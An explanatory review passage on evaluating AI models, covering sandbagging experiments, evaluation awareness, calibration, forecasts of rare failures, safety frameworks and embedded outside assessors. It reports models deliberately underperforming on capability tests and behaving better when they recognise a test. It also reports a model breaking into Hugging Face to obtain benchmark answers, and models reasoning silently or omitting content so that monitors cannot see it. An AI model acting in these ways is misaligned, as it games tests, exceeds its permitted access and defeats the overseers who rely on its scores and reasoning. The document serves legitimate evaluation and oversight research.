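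Fine-tuning on tests where the model wasn't sandbagging didn't help, which agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' result for tasks the model had never hidden. So a low score is most convincing evidence that a model cannot do a task if the model still fails after training on correct examples of that task, in a harness that suits it. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks an ability would need evidence about this strong.

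Taylor and colleagues caution that their study covers only one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a trial game. The tests had clear right answers, and a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms to serve its own goals.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists have an old test for faked memory loss. Someone who really can't remember the answers on a two-choice test will guess and get about half of them right. Someone who gets far fewer than half right must know the answers in order to avoid them.

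Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether three small language models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. The models answered ten-option questions, where guessing gets 10%, in four subjects and under four sets of instructions. Each combination of model, subject and instructions had 500 questions, for a total of 24,000 trials. When told to underperform, the models did not score significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and their lowest score was 15.6%.

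The results for economics show why:

| Model | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi. They could avoid right answers, as the last column shows, but evidently didn't interpret "underperform" as an instruction to do so. Llama responded by choosing options E and F in 58% of its answers across the four subjects, regardless of which option was right. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 points when it was told to underperform.

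Cacioli suggests watching for sudden shifts in which answer letters a model chooses. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows this up by shuffling the options, and argues that such a shift might reveal sandbagging even when the model's accuracy looks plausible. This check might miss a model that closely imitates a weaker one, because it could choose letters in the same proportions as the weaker model.

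A score well below chance would still be strong evidence that a model knows the answers. The lack of such a score is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a model trying to seem weak has no reason to do worse than a weak model would. A larger model might also be more sophisticated in how it follows an instruction to underperform.

### Changes in attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for traces of sandbagging inside four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 MMLU questions honestly, then again with an incentive to answer wrongly. For each condition, they measured how closely the outputs of every pair of attention heads varied together across the questions, and counted the top quarter of pairs as linked. They grouped heads that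 were closely linked in the honest condition, then counted how many links within those groups remained when the model was sandbagging.

The number fell in all 16 comparisons, but these cover only four models, each with four ways of forming the groups. The falls were small, from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points of all the links a head could have. Rewording the honest prompt changed the number by up to 0.24 points, so the smallest fall is only slightly larger than the variation from rewording.

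Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Niyigaba and colleagues then trained small adjustments to those heads, using a few correct demonstrations. The table compares MMLU scores under the instruction to underperform.

| Model | No elicitation | Five examples in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | Adjusting the selected heads |
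|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 74% | 77% |

Five correct examples raised Qwen's score by 46 points but lowered Mistral's by nine. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't always the best method either. On one password-locked version of Mistral, it reached at most 39%, while five examples in the prompt reached 58%. The benchmarks were all multiple-choice, the format in which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations. A tester would do well to try several methods and rely on the highest score.

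Niyigaba and colleagues don't claim that the lost links cause the underperformance. Their main comparison also relies on knowing when the model is answering honestly. If a model sandbagged without being told to, it might not answer honestly even when asked.

### Sandbagging without instructions

In all of these experiments, researchers told or trained the model to underperform. The experiments show that a model can hide an ability and how a tester might recover it, but not how often models hide abilities without being told or trained to.

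There is less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that models sometimes underperformed without instructions to do so. The scenario gave the models a motive, since they came across a document warning that a high arithmetic score would lead the developers to remove abilities. Taylor and colleagues describe scenarios like this as crafted. Such a result shows that a model will sometimes work out that underperforming serves its goals, but not that it looks for opportunities to underperform in ordinary tests.

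*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to measure how a motive to underperform affects a model's score. The model answers data-analysis questions with and without a notice that they belong to a dangerous-capability test in which a high score leads to the removal of abilities. If it does worse with the notice, its score without the notice serves as the estimate of its true ability, so researchers don't need to know that ability in advance. The method would not detect a model that held back under both conditions.

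Mowshowitz lists sandbagging among the things that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about. Outside experiments, though, sandbagging is very hard to tell from ordinary failure, because a careless answer looks much the same whether or not the model could have done better.

Taylor and colleagues also describe two ways that training might accidentally cause a model to sandbag without planning to. A developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, or might train a model not to refuse requests and end up with one that does them badly without indicating it. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch a current model that sandbagged deliberately, because the model would have to reason about its plan. A password-locked model doesn't need to do that, so it is harder to catch this way.

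### Evaluation awareness

To underperform only on dangerous-capability tests, a model has to recognise them. The simplest way to measure this evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how test-like 1,000 prompts and transcripts were, some from tests and some from real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

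Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the possibility to it, so a high score on that question doesn't show that the model would recognise a test unprompted. Developers therefore also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

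Neither measure shows whether recognising a test changes what the model does. Researchers can check this by weakening the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and observing the model's behaviour. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, so part of the model's good behaviour in tests apparently depended on recognising that it was being tested.

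Models suspecting that they are being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A behaviour test measures what a model will choose to do, such as whether it will deceive a user to finish a task. Any model that can behave well can do so whenever it suspects a test, so a good result may not carry over to real use. Suspecting a test doesn't help a model write a working attack or a correct proof, so a high score on an ability test is still valid.

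A model can score below its ability by holding back on a test, but only if it has some reason to do so. Even then, the tester can train the model on correct examples and see whether the score rises. Behaviour tests have no equivalent check, because training the model on examples of good or bad behaviour would change the tendency the tester is trying to measure.

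## Can one predict which answers will be wrong and how often rare failures occur?

Even when a test elicits a model's best performance, the score is an average and doesn't show whether the model fails the same questions every time. Someone who asks a single question wants to know whether that answer is wrong. A company whose model handles a million requests a day also needs to know how often the model will do something rare and harmful.

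*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The paper used six runs per question to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

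If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did so much more often, so their errors must cluster in particular families and may be predictable. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it, so these failure rates are probably higher than on elementary questions in general.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a similar drop for instructions about the number of words in an answer. GPT-5's score fell from 96% on single prompts to 88% for consistency across related ones, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 83% to 40%. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for medical assessment. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one of three runs, so a single run could have ranked them among the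 best.

### Calibration

A model could warn its users if its confidence matched how often it was right, a property called calibration. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each group $b$:

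$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

For the table, this is $0.2\times5+0.3\times10+0.5\times10=9$ points.

Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not show which answers are wrong. The model in the table is right 74.5% of the time overall, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 74.5% confidence in every answer, but those scores wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Needham and colleagues used for evaluation awareness. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

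Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest model assigned to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with demonstrations, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

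Researchers trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on GSM8K and 0.61 on LAMBADA, where it gave low probabilities to almost everything. On arithmetic it ranked the questions very well (AUROC 0.93) but was badly calibrated. So a predictor trained on one task may rank questions in another by difficulty without accurately estimating how often the model will fail them.

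### What post-training does to confidence

Pretraining encourages calibration because the loss penalises a model for putting too much probability on the wrong token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that this calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers. Nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-training and written reasoning could both break this calibration. On mathematics, even base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering.

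Reinforcement learning may make models overconfident partly because of the reward models it uses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that these often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence by raising the sampling temperature to 2.5, which with two options lowers a probability of 99% to about 86%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this adjustment couldn't fix.

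Recent models vary widely. These results come from *ConfidenceBench* (2026):

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 6.7 points |

Gemini Pro and Claude Opus both improved, but a human tester still had the lowest calibration error. Newer models aren't always well calibrated either. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

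Calibration also depends on the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 12 or 13 points on filling gaps in mathematical proofs for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the only models it describes as respectably calibrated. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was under one point, while Gemini's was 12. Models with similar average errors can therefore differ greatly in how safe it is to rely on their most confident answers.

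Developers can directly reward a model for calibration during training, but its confidence values may then fall within a narrow range. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained this way whose accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Fine-tuning the model on more varied confidence targets before this training reduced the problem.

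Like its stated confidence, a model's rating of a problem's difficulty can be a poor guide to whether it will answer correctly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. They recognised the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely predicted which ones they would get right. The usefulness of confidence can also depend on when it is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after one kind of distillation (training a model to imitate another), confidence was informative early in the reasoning, but later on, higher confidence could go with a lower chance of being right.

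### Predicting success from the question

Another approach is to predict errors from what the question requires rather than from the model's confidence. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, defined 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

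Each scale has a written rubric with example questions for every level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings were compared with the consensus of five people. The average agreement index was 0.86, and 0.7 usually counts as good.

They then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. In the version published in 2026, for example, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model scored 90.5% on that benchmark. It scored 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

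To predict success on individual questions, they trained one classifier per model to turn a question's 19 numbers into a probability of success. For comparison, they fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the question's text. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | AUROC from demands | AUROC from text | Calibration error from demands | Calibration error from text |
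|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point | 4 points |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points | 8 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 points | 12 points |

The demand scales helped most on unfamiliar material, where prediction is most useful. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that when a question the model failed is paired with one it got right, the failed question is predicted to be easier a quarter of the time. Reasoning models were also harder to predict. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, and current models would need even harder ones.

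### Errors on easy questions

People also predict errors from difficulty, and tend to trust a model on questions they themselves find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, checked whether that trust is justified. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, with 15 natural wordings for each. People rated the difficulty in surveys.

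Models failed more often on questions that people judged hard, so these judgements had some predictive value. But larger and more heavily post-trained models improved mainly on hard questions and kept failing some easy ones. GPT-4, for example, clearly beat GPT-3.5 on medium and hard questions but not on easy ones. With few exceptions, users could not count on a model to be right at any level of difficulty.

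Post-trained models also avoided far fewer questions than base models. They gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, because they often gave a plausible wrong answer where a base model gave none. Avoidance hardly rose with difficulty, and people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones. It is debatable whether this makes post-trained models "less reliable", because much of the base models' avoidance was text that didn't answer the question, which is of little use to a user except that the failure is easy to see.

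Later evidence supports the finding about easy questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't give a failure rate. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from older benchmarks and found that almost every frontier model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. Results on the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues used in 2026 show that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. All of this evidence concerns errors, so it doesn't settle whether newer models are better at declining questions they can't answer.

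### Selective answering and conformal prediction

A developer can make a system decline to answer whenever its confidence is below a threshold. With the invented model in the calibration table, answering only at 95% confidence raises accuracy from 74.5% to 85% but leaves half the questions unanswered. This works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence below 90% for only five of 123 answers, so a 90% threshold would have let through 22 of its 26 errors.

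Overconfidence is easy to correct if the developer has questions with known answers. *BAS* (2026) used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at about that level and never reverses the order of two answers. On a test of short factual questions, this typically cut calibration errors from 60–90 points to low single digits. But because the order stays the same, the corrected confidences are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correction also depends on how well the questions used to fit it represent real use.

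Conformal prediction gives a formal guarantee without requiring the model to be calibrated. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, the method works like this:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers. For each, calculate a score of one minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so a high score means a bad prediction.
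2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. More generally, with $n$ questions and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. The guarantee still holds for a weak model, but the sets are larger and less useful.

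The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new questions wouldn't change the probability of the data. A new system prompt can break this by changing the model's probabilities, so that right answers tend to score higher than they did on the 99 questions. A new group of users can break it by asking harder questions or writing in another language. The right answer is then more likely to score above the threshold, and the method doesn't detect this. The developer needs fresh labelled questions from the new conditions.

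Even when exchangeability holds, conformal prediction guarantees only an average rate across all questions. If five-sixths of the questions are easy and their prediction sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, the rate for the remaining sixth can be as low as 50% and the overall rate will still be 90%. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a particular question, or to a rare type of question that matters for safety.

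### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and sees no harmful output. If each run has a probability $p$ of failure, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

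If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 tests, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. The real rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million tests without a failure.

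The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure. As with benchmark questions, running 100 prompts ten times each doesn't count as 1,000 independent tests. If the model detects tests and behaves better in them, the limit doesn't apply to real use.

### Forecasting from near misses

When a test produces no failures, some prompts may still have come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Like the success rates that PassUntil measures, this probability can be far too low to detect in a single attempt.

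Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=K\,n^{-c}$$

where $K$ and $c$ are positive constants. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, gives some reason to expect this pattern. On suitable scales the formula is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test and then extend.

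In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.005%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.03%. If $Q$ is the probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, then $-\ln Q$ falls from about 10 to about 8 when $n$ increases tenfold, which multiplies it by 0.8. If this pattern continues, the next two values are 6.4 and 5.1, so one query in 10,000 should exceed about 0.17%, and one in 100,000 about 0.6%.

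The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of queries, just as repeated attempts raise the chance of solving a task. If each query has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk in much larger sets, and compared the results with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the risk scores of all the test queries. The table converts the average errors into the factors by which forecasts were typically off.

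| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the single worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a given risk | Factor of 6–7 | Factor of 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the typical error, a factor of 50, covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The probabilities were so small that even these errors amounted to less than two percentage points on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

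Those experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

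They also tested whether system prompts could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Forecasts are most needed when no prompt in the small test has made the bad answer more likely than not, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

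The larger sets had at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a million uses already reaches that limit, and a popular model quickly passes a million uses. The forecast is also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, because the line is fitted to only ten queries.

Like the rule of three and conformal prediction, the method assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers break this assumption when they change their requests after seeing what fails. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so developers can update the forecast as the queries change.

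## What can an overseer conclude from forecasts and tests?

Suppose a developer planning a new model wants to know whether it will be able to break into a company's network without human help. Several developers have published capability thresholds for such dangers, meaning levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. An overseer, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator or the developer's own safety team, has to judge whether the model will cross the threshold.

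### One decision from start to finish

In an invented example, the developer measures hacking ability with 200 simulated break-ins and sets the threshold at a 50% success rate. Its current model succeeds 12% of the time.

Before training, the developer can only forecast the model's score from smaller models. The forecast is 30%, with an 80% interval from 15% to 50%, which leaves about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. The developer can use this to decide when to start work on safeguards, even though it can't establish whether the model will be dangerous. If the safeguards take six months to build and training takes four, a developer that waits for the test result will have a finished model that it can't safely use for six months.

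Testing should begin during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer's staff may use a model internally long before the public does. Its main example is an OpenAI model that broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark.

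Suppose the finished model scores 30%, as predicted. With 200 independent tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 36%, well below the threshold. But people will go on improving the software around the model, and the developer may train it further. Suppose a better harness and further training each add 0.5 to the log odds of success:

| What changes after the test | Success rate |
|---|---|
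| Nothing | 30% |
| Better harness | 41% |
| Better harness and further training | 54% |
| Both, if the true rate was 36% at the time of the test | 60% |

The developer can allow for this by setting an alert level below the threshold. Here that level would have to be about 21%, which leaves room for improvements and an unlucky choice of tasks. A score of 30% should therefore already trigger the safeguards.

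Real improvements can be larger than these. OpenAI's two changes to the ARC-AGI-3 harness almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. An equal change in log odds would raise the invented model's success rate from 30% to 63%, though the ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a simple success rate.

In August 2026, Anthropic had to judge how much its models were speeding up AI research. Its public Risk Report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

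In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates, as METR's own wide interval for Anthropic's acceleration shows.

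### What laws and safety frameworks ask for

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a crude forecast of risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that a model will cross it. They can calculate compute before training, so the rule can apply before there is a model to test. But compute is a better guide to a model's general ability than to any particular dangerous ability.

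Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must divide risks into tiers and forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their assumptions. They must also test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation and leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test.

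Developers' frameworks put more weight on tests than on forecasts. The table includes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

| Document | Forecasts | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Estimated dates for reaching the next risk tier | Required, with a safety margin |
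| Google DeepMind (2025) | Implied by the alert level, which should warn of a threshold the model may reach before the next tests | Repeated regularly |
| Anthropic (2024) | Informal forecast of gains from training and elicitation before the next tests | Required, on versions without safety training that could hide an ability |
| OpenAI (2025) | No separate step | Automated tests, with closer investigation where needed |

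In the invented example, the most important forecast is how far the score might rise before the next test, and Anthropic's 2024 policy asked for that kind of forecast. The Code's estimated dates are more useful for planning safeguards, but a signatory could give a range of dates so wide that no result would contradict it.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as they are in those industries.

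The simplest safety case says that the model can't do the dangerous thing, so it would be safe even if every safeguard failed. For the hacking example, this inability argument needs three premises besides the low score:

1. Coverage: a model that fails these tests couldn't carry out or substantially help with a real attack.
2. Elicitation: the testers got close to the best performance that an attacker could get.
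3. Honest effort: the model didn't underperform deliberately.

To support coverage, security experts can list the steps in real attacks and test the ones that every route depends on. They can make the tests easier than a real attack, for instance by telling the model where the weak point is, because a model that fails the easy version will probably fail the hard one. But passing the easy version doesn't show that a model could carry out a real attack, so once models start passing, testers can no longer use these tests to rule the ability out. A model that fails every complete break-in when working alone might also still supply the one step that a human attacker couldn't do.

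The best evidence that elicitation hasn't missed a capability is that the model still fails after fine-tuning on correct examples, with a suitable harness and many attempts. A second team that tries independently and gains little would add some confidence. The testers need to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals and failures look the same in a score. They also need a realistic estimate of the attacker's budget, because an attacker who can steal the weights can fine-tune the model for as long as they can afford to.

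Fine-tuning also supports the premise that a model is making an honest effort, because in the sandbagging studies it usually recovered much of the ability that researchers had taught models to hide. Testers can look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity or check its reasoning for plans to underperform.

If a developer is 90% sure of each of the three premises, and its reasons for doubt are independent, it can be only about 73% sure that all three hold. If one fails, the model might still be harmless, but the developer could no longer conclude that from the argument. A run of tests without a harmful act doesn't solve this problem, because it puts a bound on how often the model fails, not on what it could do.

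Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes companies' claims about losing control of AI as too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Her objection is strongest for claims about what models are inclined to do. A claim that a model is unable to hack can at least be tested on tasks that the model either completes or doesn't.

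### Who can check

Much of the evidence for a safety case is private, so outsiders can check it only if the developer gives them access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

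Anthropic can redact non-public information. It said it heavily redacted METR's October assessment to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to place a lot of trust in METR's reading of it, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

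OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced pilots with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research test for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal activity. The table combines OpenAI's plans, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

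| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | One selected run, with agreed access |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
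| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

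These pilots concern alignment and safeguards, so none of them directly checks whether a model has crossed a threshold for hacking or biological weapons. They could still support the honest-effort premise. Apollo and Transluce can tell the public when a redaction affects their conclusions, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings. But under the restriction on internal-only models, the public might not learn of a serious problem for as long as OpenAI keeps the model in-house.

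The US government can also examine some models early. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives it access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public has little basis for judging how good the framework's tests are. Thirty days is also short for thorough elicitation, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for months before the government gets access.

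### Reasoning without visible text

For several years, a model that had to write out its plans could hardly cheat on a test or underperform on purpose without leaving some trace. Taylor and colleagues therefore expected basic monitoring to catch deliberate sandbagging.

That argument is now weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had got beyond problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding to fail a test probably takes less reasoning than that, though solving mathematics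 problems this way doesn't show that a model would plan anything harmful.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

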